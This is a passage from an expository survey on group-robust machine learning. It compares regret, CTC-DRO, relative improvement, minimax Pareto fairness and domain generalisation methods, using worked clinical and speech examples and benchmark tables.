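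But groups can have poor data because somebody neglected them. Suppose a clinic has routinely ordered a blood test for younger patients and rarely for older ones. The lowest achievable error rate is 5% for younger patients and 30% for older ones, and the clinic can choose between two models:

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable error rate | 5% | 30% | |
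| Model A | 9% | 31% | 4 points (younger) |
| Model B | 12% | 30% | 7 points (younger) |

By regret, model A is better and younger patients are the badly served group, although older patients are more than three times as likely to get a wrong diagnosis. By raw loss, model B is better, though it makes three more errors than model A per 100 younger patients and only one fewer per 100 older patients. Neither model brings the error rate for older patients close to 5%.

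*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that if two groups' records describe the same population but one group's include additional tests, that group's lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided its model can ignore the extra tests. The paper uses this result to argue for regret, because zero regret means in every group that no model in the class could do better. That is true, but at this clinic the lowest achievable loss depends on which tests the clinic ordered. Older patients with zero regret have the best model their records allow, but they may still have a strong complaint about the tests missing from those records.

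The constants can reflect who is responsible for the gap. If nobody could have predicted older patients' outcomes any better, the clinic can reasonably set their constant at 30%. If the whole gap comes from the missing test, the clinic could set it at 5%, the rate they might have had with the test, which makes the two groups' constants equal again. If 10 of the 25 points come from biology and the rest from neglect, the constant would be 15%. Medical research might show how much of the gap comes from each cause, but it can't settle whether younger patients should accept more errors to make up for the clinic's neglect.

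Słowik and Bottou use regret for training but not to judge whether the results are good enough. They recommend first finding the best performance the chosen model can reach on each group separately, then deciding whether those results are acceptable. If they aren't, there is no point in using DRO, because no shared model in the same class can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. The developers should instead find out whether the problem is too little data, poor data or an unsuitable model. In the clinic, that would mean ordering the blood test. This seems the best use of regret, but it protects older patients only if someone is willing to reject a 30% error rate.

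The lowest achievable loss is also hard to estimate for small groups. A model trained on 50 records may do badly on new patients, which makes the group look harder to predict than it is. The estimate is then too high, and the group gets too little priority in training. If the clinic instead measures the loss on the same 50 records, the estimate may be too low, which would give the group too much priority. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding other groups' data at a reduced weight and choosing the weight that works best on separate records from the small group. Regret also takes more computation, because Agarwal and Zhang's method fits a model to every group. Hastings and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a method that has the same target for squared loss.

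### When losses are in different units

In speech recognition, raw losses can fail to show which languages a model recognises badly. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) study models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a standard loss for speech. The model gives a probability to each way of lining up the correct transcript with the recording, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. Each probability is a product with one factor per time step, so longer recordings usually have higher losses even when the model transcribes them well. In one set of languages, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best recognised.

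Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript didn't help. It also gives long recordings, which contain the most information, less influence on training. In one test, the error rate on the worst language was 86.6% with plain group DRO, 91.5% with losses divided by recording length, and 170.7% with losses divided by transcript length. (The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%.) Bartelds and colleagues say that an ideal loss would measure only the excess over each language's irreducible loss, but that the irreducible loss is hard to estimate for speech.

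Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes to group DRO. First, it compares languages on batches with roughly the same total length of audio, about 50 seconds. Second, it slows the growth of weights that are already large, by replacing group DRO's update with

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_q\, C_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)$$

and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The designer sets $\alpha$, and a large value brings back group DRO. If two languages had fixed losses of 3 and 1, group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CTC-DRO would settle at 80% and 20%. The method is therefore a compromise between averaging and protecting only the worst group.

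The researchers tested five sets of six languages on two existing speech models, MMS and XLS-R, with one hour of training data per language. They repeated the first two sets with more data, for 14 settings in all. These are four of them:

| Error rate (worst language / average) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, MMS | 60.8% / 23.4% | 86.6% / 30.5% | 56.8% / 22.9% |
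| Set 2, XLS-R, more data | 97.2% / 28.0% | 102.9% / 44.0% | 51.4% / 18.8% |
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2% / 17.0% | 38.0% / 25.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |
| Set 5, MMS | 90.0% / 26.0% | 62.2% / 29.2% | 57.5% / 24.3% |

Group DRO gave the worst language a higher error rate than ordinary training did in seven of the 14 settings, and it raised the average error rate in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and the average in 13. The large gains are convincing, but some of the small ones may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated set 3 with four random starting points, CTC-DRO beat ordinary training in only two of the four runs on each model.

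For MMS on set 5, removing either change raised the worst language's error rate, from 57.5% to 84.6% without the length matching and to 102.1% without the smoothing. But the lower average in that setting comes entirely from Japanese, where the error rate fell from 90.0% to 57.5%. Error rates rose in the other five languages, for example from 5.4% to 10.9% in German and from 30.2% to 39.2% in Hebrew.

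### Sharing out the possible improvement

Regret subtracts a different amount from each group's loss, but still treats a one-unit shortfall as equally serious everywhere. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose measuring how much of its possible improvement each group receives:

$$\rho_k(\theta) = \frac{C_k(\theta_0) - C_k(\theta)}{C_k(\theta_0) - \min_{\theta'} C_k(\theta')}$$

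Here $\theta_0$ is a simple baseline model, such as one that predicts the average outcome for everybody. A group's score is 100% if the model does as well as the group's own best model, 0 if it matches the baseline, and negative if it does worse. Training maximises the lowest score.

Han and colleagues treat the groups as parties bargaining over a shared model. If they can't agree, they all get the baseline. Maximising the lowest relative improvement then matches a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two parties, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

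- No other option is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Swapping the parties' labels doesn't change the result.
- The units in which each party's losses are measured don't matter.
- Widening the options without changing the baseline or the other party's best outcome never harms a party.

Group DRO and minimax regret also correspond to known bargaining solutions, but neither meets the condition on units. Han and colleagues don't claim their criterion is always best and advise designers to decide which conditions matter in their own setting.

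The constant source and the coin show how much the criteria can differ. Suppose the model may give any estimate from 0 to 1 and the baseline estimate is 0. The last row of the table uses another criterion that Han and colleagues discuss, which maximises the smallest improvement over the baseline in absolute units.

| Yardstick | Estimate | Loss (constant / coin) | Relative improvement (constant / coin) |
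|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.50 | 0.160 / 0.250 | −1,500% / 100% |
| Regret | 0.30 | 0.040 / 0.290 | −300% / 84% |
| Relative improvement | 0.17 | 0.004 / 0.361 | 56% / 56% |
| Absolute improvement | 0.10 | 0 / 0.410 | 100% / 36% |

The baseline is already close to the constant source, so that source can gain at most 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the coin. Relative improvement treats these two gains as equal. Whether that is fair depends on what the losses measure. If they are in arbitrary units, like the speech losses, we have no reason to compare them directly. But relative improvement would require each language's lowest achievable loss, which is hard to estimate for speech. If a unit of loss does the same harm to everyone, treating a gain of 0.01 as equal to a gain of 0.25 is harder to defend.

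Han and colleagues' main example with real data is open to this objection. They predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age, which is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers'. Minimax regret gives white workers a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%, while their method gives both groups 57%. They present the −74% as a failure of regret, but if the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 units for non-white workers, switching from regret to relative improvement lowers white workers' loss by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' loss by 2.5 units.

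Such differences are common. The possible improvement differed between the two groups by more than a factor of two in 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor.

Relative improvement guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, as long as the baseline belongs to the model class. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the chosen model's lowest score can't be negative. Minimax regret doesn't guarantee this, as the white workers' result shows.

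The result then depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline estimate in the example were 1 instead of 0, the chosen estimate would move from 0.17 to 0.36. A clinic that used its current model as the baseline, so that no patients lose out, might get that model's results back unchanged. This would happen if the model already had the lowest average loss in its class, with every group counting in the average, because any change that helped one group would then harm another and give it a negative score. If the current model were the ERM classifier from the toy problem, the minority would keep its 42% error rate. Han and colleagues advise against baselines that are already a compromise between groups, and recommend a simple default or sometimes an older model that uses less information.

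## Who gains and who loses when training targets the worst group?

The choice of groups and performance measure determines what training optimizes, but not who benefits on new cases. In experiments comparing group robustness methods with ERM, sometimes the worst-served group gains while others lose, sometimes no group gains, and sometimes every group loses. The same model can have different outcomes on different performance measures.

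### Where the worst-served group gains

Group DRO's clearest gains come from datasets with a known shortcut, but much simpler methods achieve most of them. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and Civil Comments, and kept those with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for sampling equally from every group, 78.8% for discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest, and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead over discarding examples comes entirely from MultiNLI; on the other three datasets, discarding examples averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

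These comparisons depend heavily on how well researchers tune ERM. With Idrissi and colleagues' tuning, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, and JTT no longer had a clear advantage on either dataset. Those scores are 12.9 and 32.5 points higher than ERM's in Liu and colleagues' experiments with JTT. But ERM needed group labels for tuning to do this well. When the researchers chose its settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points.

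Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show who loses when it improves. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across the classes.

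For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 50 of them along with 18 healthy patients. After training that targets the ill patients, it flags 85 of them and 135 healthy ones. Accuracy on the ill patients, the worse-served group, rises from 50% to 85%, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 74% to 39%, and total errors rise from 68 to 150. The model now detects 35 more ill patients, but it also sends 117 more healthy patients for unnecessary tests.

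Yang and colleagues also found that the gains depend on the type of imbalance. In their hardest setting, the methods had no labels for attributes such as sex, so they had to use the classes as groups. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert, where one class is much rarer than the other. On another set of chest X-rays, where the main imbalance was between types of patient, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.6% to 67.4%.

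### Better ranking, worse probabilities

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) measures several effects of robust training on the detection of toxic comments. Toxicity detectors often treat the mention of an identity, such as "Muslim" or "gay", as a sign of toxicity because abusive comments mention these identities so often. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments in three ways: with ERM, with fixed weights that favoured rare groups, and with group DRO. Each group was defined by the identity mentioned in a comment and the comment's label. The 20,000 test comments included 18,217 that mentioned no identity, called background comments, and between 83 and 566 for each of eight identities.

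The results for comments that mention white people show the trade most clearly:

| | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a toxic background comment scores above a harmless identity comment | 78.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Chance that a toxic identity comment scores above a harmless background comment | 94.8% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Harmless identity comments with a predicted chance of toxicity above 90% | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

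Group DRO improved the measure in the first row for all eight identities. It worsened the measure in the second row for all four identities with enough toxic comments to estimate it, and for each of those four the loss was larger than the gain. The models became no better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same identity. Group DRO therefore mostly lowered the scores of identity comments relative to background comments. This helps people whose harmless comments a moderator might otherwise remove and harms targets of abuse, who may belong to the same identity group.

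Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. If only 60% of the comments with a score of about 80% are toxic, the error for those comments is 0.20. Group DRO raised the overall error from 0.013 to 0.134. (The second figure is probably slightly too high. The paper's errors for background and identity comments imply an overall error of at most about 0.12.)

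Extra weight on toxic comments can cause this kind of error. About 8% of the comments are toxic. If training gave toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, it would multiply the predicted odds of toxicity by 11.5, so a comment with a 10% chance of being toxic would get a score of 56%. Surana tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, which moves every score towards or away from 50%, but it didn't help. Correcting an error caused by extra weight requires shifting all the scores in the same direction, so a different method might work better.

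Poor calibration also undermines human review. Setting aside the 30% of comments about which the ERM model was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, setting aside more comments raised the error rate.

The study is good evidence that worst-group training can worsen a model's probabilities while improving its ranking, but it covers only one small model and some very small groups. Group DRO kept 83% of the group weight on background comments, so it may not have had much chance to work as intended.

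### Where nobody gains

Worst-group training has done less well on medical records. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions using three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, settings chosen by worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO.

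The alternatives rarely beat ERM for any group. One exception was balanced sampling, which improved calibration for Black patients in one task. DRO with age groups did worse than ERM, particularly for younger patients. The comparison somewhat favoured ERM, because the DRO models reused the network size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) that worked best for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments suggest that group DRO may need much stronger regularisation.

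Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found a similar result with images. None of the methods they tested, including group DRO and JTT, did significantly better for the worst-served group than ERM with balanced sampling.

ERM does particularly well in a more recent benchmark. For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned every method separately on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They split each dataset into two groups and tested whether each method could narrow the gap between them without making either group worse off than under the tuned ERM model. The table shows the average score of the worse-served group. Scores are accuracies, except for the two skin disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where they are the area under the curve (AUC),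 the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset (groups) | ERM | Group DRO | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 83.76 | 83.50 | 83.89 |
| UTKFace (race) | 91.78 | 91.41 | 92.19 |
| FairFace (gender) | 66.34 | 65.22 | 67.69 |
| Facet (gender) | 64.25 | 64.07 | 64.94 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 84.67 | 83.98 | 84.67 |
| Fitz17k (skin type) | 88.39 | 90.06 | 90.15 |
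| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.45 | 84.52 |

Tan and colleagues count group DRO as helping both groups on one dataset, helping the worse-served group at the other's expense on another, and harming both on five. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so this is stronger evidence that group DRO has no reliable advantage than that it does harm. Random augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, met the no-harm condition on all seven datasets, although it was not designed to make models fairer.

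Group DRO helped the worse-served group on five of the seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. A hospital that relied on its validation results could therefore adopt a method that harms both groups.

Tan and colleagues also warn that Waterbirds may make fairness methods look more effective than they are. Several methods raised both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on datasets with social groups, perhaps because a model's reliance on image backgrounds is easier to remove than the causes of social disparities.

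*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested twelve other fairness methods, alone and in combination, with seven types of model. The models predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study measured the equalised-odds gap, the difference between groups in the rates of correct detections and false alarms, with groups defined by race and gender.

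Single methods narrowed the gap in only 22.3% of runs, and combinations in 26.2%. On average, single methods widened the gap by 0.07 and lowered AUC by 0.011, while combinations widened it by 0.16 and lowered AUC by 0.048. The best combination reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and lowered AUC from 0.824 to about 0.813, but Souligne and colleagues chose it after seeing the results of many runs.

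The same methods generally narrowed gaps in artificial data, where the researchers had planted the bias each method was meant to correct. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that a method's success depends on whether it targets the cause of a disparity. But the main results for stroke patients are gaps, not figures for each group, and a gap can narrow simply because the better-served patients lost accuracy.

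### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose group A has a lower loss than group B under the original model $\theta$. A new model $\theta'$ that narrows the gap levels down if

$$C_A(\theta') > C_A(\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad C_B(\theta') \ge C_B(\theta)$$

If $C_B$ also rises, everybody loses. If $C_B$ falls, the change is a trade, however much it costs group A.

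A single method can combine a trade with levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a model that screens for lung cancer. Suppose the model detects 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. The developers relabel some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which raises their detection rate to 80% but adds false alarms. If any more false alarms would be unacceptable, the developers can close the remaining gap only by relabelling some white patients as "low risk". This second change misses ten more cases for every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and finds no extra cases in Black patients. Someone who sees only the first and last models would think Black patients gained because white patients lost.

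Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this is a natural result of requiring equality and then maximising accuracy. Requiring equal detection rates doesn't set the rate, so 20% for everyone satisfies the requirement as well as 80%. The most accurate way to meet it is to change the least certain predictions in both groups. Relabelling someone with a 51% chance of cancer as "low risk" adds only 0.02 expected errors, while relabelling someone with a 20% chance as "high risk" adds 0.60. Missing a few more cancers in the better-served group therefore reduces accuracy less than finding many more in the other group.

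Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated levelling down with example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In each case, the gap between groups narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. Standard fairness reports don't show this because they give only the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down can rarely be justified, especially in medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself.

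As an alternative, they propose minimum rates, such as a detection rate of at least 85% for every group. A minimum gives developers no reason to lower a rate that is already above it. Raising the rate for a group below the minimum can still cause more false alarms, and somebody has to choose the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues trained X-ray models with a penalty for unequal detection and false-alarm rates. With a large enough penalty, the gaps between ethnic groups disappeared, but AUC fell and calibration worsened in every group.

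Surana's results show that worst-group training can also level down on a measure it doesn't target. Group DRO nearly closed the gap in calibration error between identity and background comments, mainly by raising the error for background comments from 0.010 to 0.118. It also raised the error for seven of the eight identities. The exception was comments that mention Jewish people, of which the test data contained only 83.

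### Why minimax is different from equality

Worst-group training does not penalize gaps between groups' risks, so in theory it gives no incentive to harm a well-served group unless this helps the worst-served one. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) formalize this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They call a classifier Pareto-optimal if no other available classifier is better for one group without being worse for another. Among these classifiers, they select the $h^*$ that minimizes the highest group risk, $\max_a r_a(h)$, where $r_a(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ on group $a$.

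Their Lemma 3.2 compares $h^*$ with any classifier $h_{ER}$ that gives every group the same risk. For every group $a$,

$$r_a(h_{ER}) \;\ge\; \max_b r_b(h^*) \;\ge\; r_a(h^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $h^*$ has the lowest possible maximum risk, and the maximum risk of $h_{ER}$ is the risk it gives every group. The second holds because no group's risk exceeds the maximum. An equal-risk classifier is therefore never better than $h^*$ for any group. If $h^*$ has error rates of 10% and 25%, an equal-risk classifier must have an error rate of at least 25% on both groups, which raises the first group's error rate by at least 15 points without lowering the second's.

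A policymaker who still wants equality can start from $h^*$ and worsen the predictions for the better-served groups until every group's risk equals the highest one. By the lemma, the resulting classifier is at least as good for every group as any other equal-risk classifier. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision whether to equalize risks to policymakers.

With more than two groups, aiming for a smaller gap can also harm the worst-served group. Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 28% and 30% for three groups, and another has 20%, 21% and 32%. The second has the smaller gap between best and worst (12 points versus 20), but minimax selects the first because its highest error rate is lower.

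The lemma compares minimax with equality, not with ERM. Compared with ERM, $h^*$ is guaranteed only not to raise the highest group risk. Other groups' risks can rise a lot, as the majority's does in Słowik and Bottou's toy problem.

Real training can also fall short of $h^*$. Group DRO minimises the highest loss but doesn't require Pareto optimality, so it treats error rates of 10% and 25% as no better than 24% and 25%. Choosing the second pair over the first would be levelling down. The lemma also concerns expected loss across the whole population, while training uses a sample. A model can therefore reduce the worst group's loss on its training cases and increase it on new ones, which may be what happened in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. Even a lower loss on new cases doesn't guarantee better results on every measure that matters to users, such as calibration or precision.

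### When does one group's gain require another's loss?

Martinez and colleagues also work out when groups have to compete, assuming unlimited data and a model that can make any prediction. If $\mu_a$ is the weight on group $a$, the best prediction for people with features $x$ is

$$h^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a)\, p(y \mid x, a)}{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a)}$$

This is a weighted average of the groups' true probabilities $p(y \mid x, a)$. Groups therefore compete only where people in different groups have the same features but different chances of the outcome.

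Suppose younger and older patients are equally likely to have certain symptoms, but 20% of the younger patients with these symptoms have a disease, compared with 60% of the older ones. If the model doesn't know patients' ages and training gives the groups equal weight, it predicts 40%, which adds 0.04 to each group's squared loss. With 75% of the weight on older patients, it predicts 50%, which adds 0.09 for younger patients and 0.01 for older ones. If the records include age, the model can predict 20% for younger patients and 60% for older ones, which avoids the added loss for both groups. There is also no trade-off if younger and older patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the disease.

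This may explain why Pfohl and colleagues found so little benefit from worst-group methods. Their models were flexible, had plenty of data, and in the largest database received each patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs. ERM could therefore fit each group fairly well without fitting another worse. Pfohl and colleagues caution that worst-group methods might help with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance.

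Flexibility is not enough if a group has as little data as the waterbirds on land. Larger models also don't consistently treat groups more equally. Tan and colleagues tested existing image-and-text models without further training. For the Gemma 3 family, the average accuracy gap between groups was 10.5 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, 2.1 for 12 billion and 3.2 for 27 billion. For LLaVA-1.6, the gap rose from 3.9 points with 7 billion parameters to 7.3 with 34 billion.

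Wrong labels are another problem. The labels in Zhang and colleagues' X-ray data came from software that reads radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labelled as showing no disease and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients aged 80 and over, the oldest group, and the models also performed much worse for older patients. Giving the oldest patients extra weight could therefore teach a model more wrong labels. The errors also make it hard to tell how poorly the model performs for them, since the test labels come from the same software.

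### Can more data replace the trade?

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that developers who want better results for a group may need to collect more of its records, or new kinds of measurement. More records can help if the model has seen too few people from the group, but they can't make up for a missing measurement, such as the blood test the clinic rarely ordered for older patients.

Collecting more data of every kind may not help either. Extra images of waterbirds on water would mainly strengthen the shortcut of classifying birds by their background. Idrissi and colleagues balanced Waterbirds by discarding all but 224 of its 4,795 training images, leaving 56 in each group. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ERM on the full set. They conclude that "just collect more data" is questionable advice when the goal is worst-group accuracy.

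In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study which groups' data to collect on a fixed budget. They use a simplified mathematical model with four groups to calculate how the mix of training data affects average accuracy when each group counts equally. A balanced mix reaches 92.1%, but about a tenth of the mixes they considered reach at least 91.8%, including some that are far from balanced. They also trained models on 343 mixes for each of four real or partly artificial datasets, and many unbalanced mixes again did about as well as the balanced one. A developer may therefore not need as many examples from a group whose data are very expensive to collect as from the others.

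Their method estimates which small change to the mix would raise this average fastest. In one test on a version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original mix and 36.6% after the researchers repeated images to balance the groups. It rose to 54.1% when they instead repeated images to match the mix their method recommended. They chose the original mix because the theory predicted a large advantage over balancing, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The method targets average accuracy across groups, and Pan and colleagues have no general proof that this helps the worst-served group.

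Pretraining on broader data can sometimes help the worst group before anyone collects records for the task. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently when they started from models trained on larger and more varied image collections.

Better data can lower one group's error rate without raising another's, which reweighting often can't do. But on a fixed budget, collecting more records from older patients can mean collecting fewer from younger ones. Records from other hospitals may be cheaper, but they describe different patients, examined by different doctors with different equipment.

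## Should hospitals, countries or cameras count as groups?

A model trained on records from several hospitals is often used in a hospital that supplied none of them. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines it as training on several domains, or sources of data, to predict well in another domain from which the developer has no data. This can only work if something stays the same across domains. Each method makes a different assumption about what that is, and nobody can test the assumption in advance.

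Accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a model to detect tumours in small image patches from tissue slides. It correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a hospital not in the training data. Earlier work suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

### Three hospitals and three targets

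Suppose the training records come from three hospitals with 9,000, 900 and 100 patients. If $C_k$ is the average loss at hospital $k$, $n_k$ its number of patients, $n$ the total number of patients and $K$ the number of hospitals, the designer could minimise any of these:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, C_k}_{\text{pooled average}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k C_k}_{\text{average over domains}} \qquad \underbrace{\max_k C_k}_{\text{worst domain}}$$

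The pooled average gives every patient 1/10,000 of the weight. The average over domains gives each hospital a third of the weight, so a patient in the largest hospital gets 1/27,000 and a patient in the smallest gets 1/300, which is 90 times as much. Worst-domain training can put all the weight on one hospital.

The three targets can select three different models:

| Model | Error rate by hospital (largest / middle / smallest) | Pooled average | Average over hospitals | Worst hospital |
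|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% / 8% / 30% | **4.6%** | 14% | 30% |
| B | 7% / 8% / 15% | 7.2% | **10%** | 15% |
| C | 12% / 12% / 12% | 12% | 12% | **12%** |

Switching from A to B prevents 15 errors at the smallest hospital and adds 270 at the largest. Switching from B to C prevents 3 more and adds 486 at the other two.

The 90-to-1 weighting is hard to defend if these three hospitals are the only ones that will ever use the model. Misdiagnoses harm patients rather than hospitals, and the weighting would favour the smallest hospital's patients even if the model already served them best.

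Weighting hospitals equally makes more sense if the smallest one represents many others. Suppose the model will also be used at $N$ rural hospitals that resemble the smallest one and have 100 patients each. If every patient counts equally, model A makes $462 + 30N$ errors and model B makes $717 + 15N$. They tie at 17 new hospitals, and B is better beyond that. Model C overtakes B only after 161. Equal weight per hospital is a rough correction for a sample with too few rural patients, although a forecast of where the model will be used would give better weights than a third each. Equal weighting also relies heavily on a few records. An error rate of 15% measured on 100 patients has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and one rural hospital may not resemble the rest.

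*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on a uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee across all test distributions that spread their cases widely enough over the possible inputs. This supports equal weight per hospital only by analogy, because the theorem is about inputs rather than hospitals, and three hospitals may treat much the same kinds of patient. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the same error rate on any distribution, which is unlikely when one hospital has 100 records and another has 9,000.

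A domain can matter for its own sake or only as evidence about other domains. Hospitals can matter in both ways. Accuracy at a particular wildlife camera doesn't matter for its own sake, so cameras belong in an uncertainty set only as evidence about other domains. Koh and colleagues treat cameras as domains in one of their ten datasets, but their score for that dataset gives every species equal weight, because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor. For satellite images, they report accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest, since people in every region may depend on the maps.

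### Does training for the worst known domain help in a new one?

In most benchmark results, treating domains as groups doesn't improve accuracy on new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn and training 45,900 networks in total. Accuracy on the held-out domains averaged 67.0% for ERM and 65.5% for group DRO with domains as groups. About three-quarters of that gap came from one dataset, DomainNet. No method beat ERM by more than a percentage point.

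Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in data from real applications, with a different target for each dataset:

| Task (domains) | Score | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours (hospitals) | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals (cameras) | Average over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Wheat heads (photo sessions) | Average over sessions | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Land use (regions and years) | Worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
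| Wealth (countries) | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews (users) | 10th percentile of users | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments (identities mentioned) | Worst group | 56.0 | 70.0 |

ERM was also ahead on the three datasets left out of the table. Some of the gaps, including the one for tumours, are no larger than the variation between runs. The exception to ERM's lead is toxic comments, the only dataset in which all the test groups appeared in training.

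More recent papers often reprint old scores for this comparison. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for ERM and 84.4% for group DRO on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but takes both figures from earlier work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) breaks the DomainNet scores down by held-out domain. Group DRO scores below ERM on all six, including the hardest, a set of quick line drawings (9.3% against 12.2%), so it is worse in the worst case as well as on average. In *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025), the averages over five datasets are 63.9% for ERM and 60.7% for group DRO, both with an older type of network. ERM with a newer type averaged 72.2%, and that 8.3-point gain is much larger than the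 3.2-point gap between the two objectives.

A small experiment in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why group DRO can fail here. A model has to sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes. A digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour is therefore better than one that uses only shape in both training domains, and in every blend of them. Group DRO protects only against the worst training domain, so its objective doesn't favour shape, and the test domain lies outside its uncertainty set. Its accuracy on the test domain was 29.0%, compared with 27.9% for ERM.

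Another approach is to tell the model which domain each input comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) does this with a short description, such as "a pencil sketch". On PACS, this mostly did better than ERM on pooled data, though only barely for the largest models. This fits Martinez and colleagues' result that there is a trade-off between groups only where the model can't tell them apart.

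### Aiming for most domains

Quantile risk minimisation, which Eastwood and colleagues propose, lies between the typical domain and the worst one. It assumes that training domains and future domains are random draws from the same population of domains. The designer picks a level $\alpha$ and looks for the model with the smallest $t$ such that

$$\Pr_{e}\big(C_e(\theta) \le t\big) \ge \alpha$$

where $e$ is a randomly drawn domain. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the loss should be no more than $t$ in at least nine domains out of ten. At 0.5 the target is the median domain, and at 1 it is the worst.

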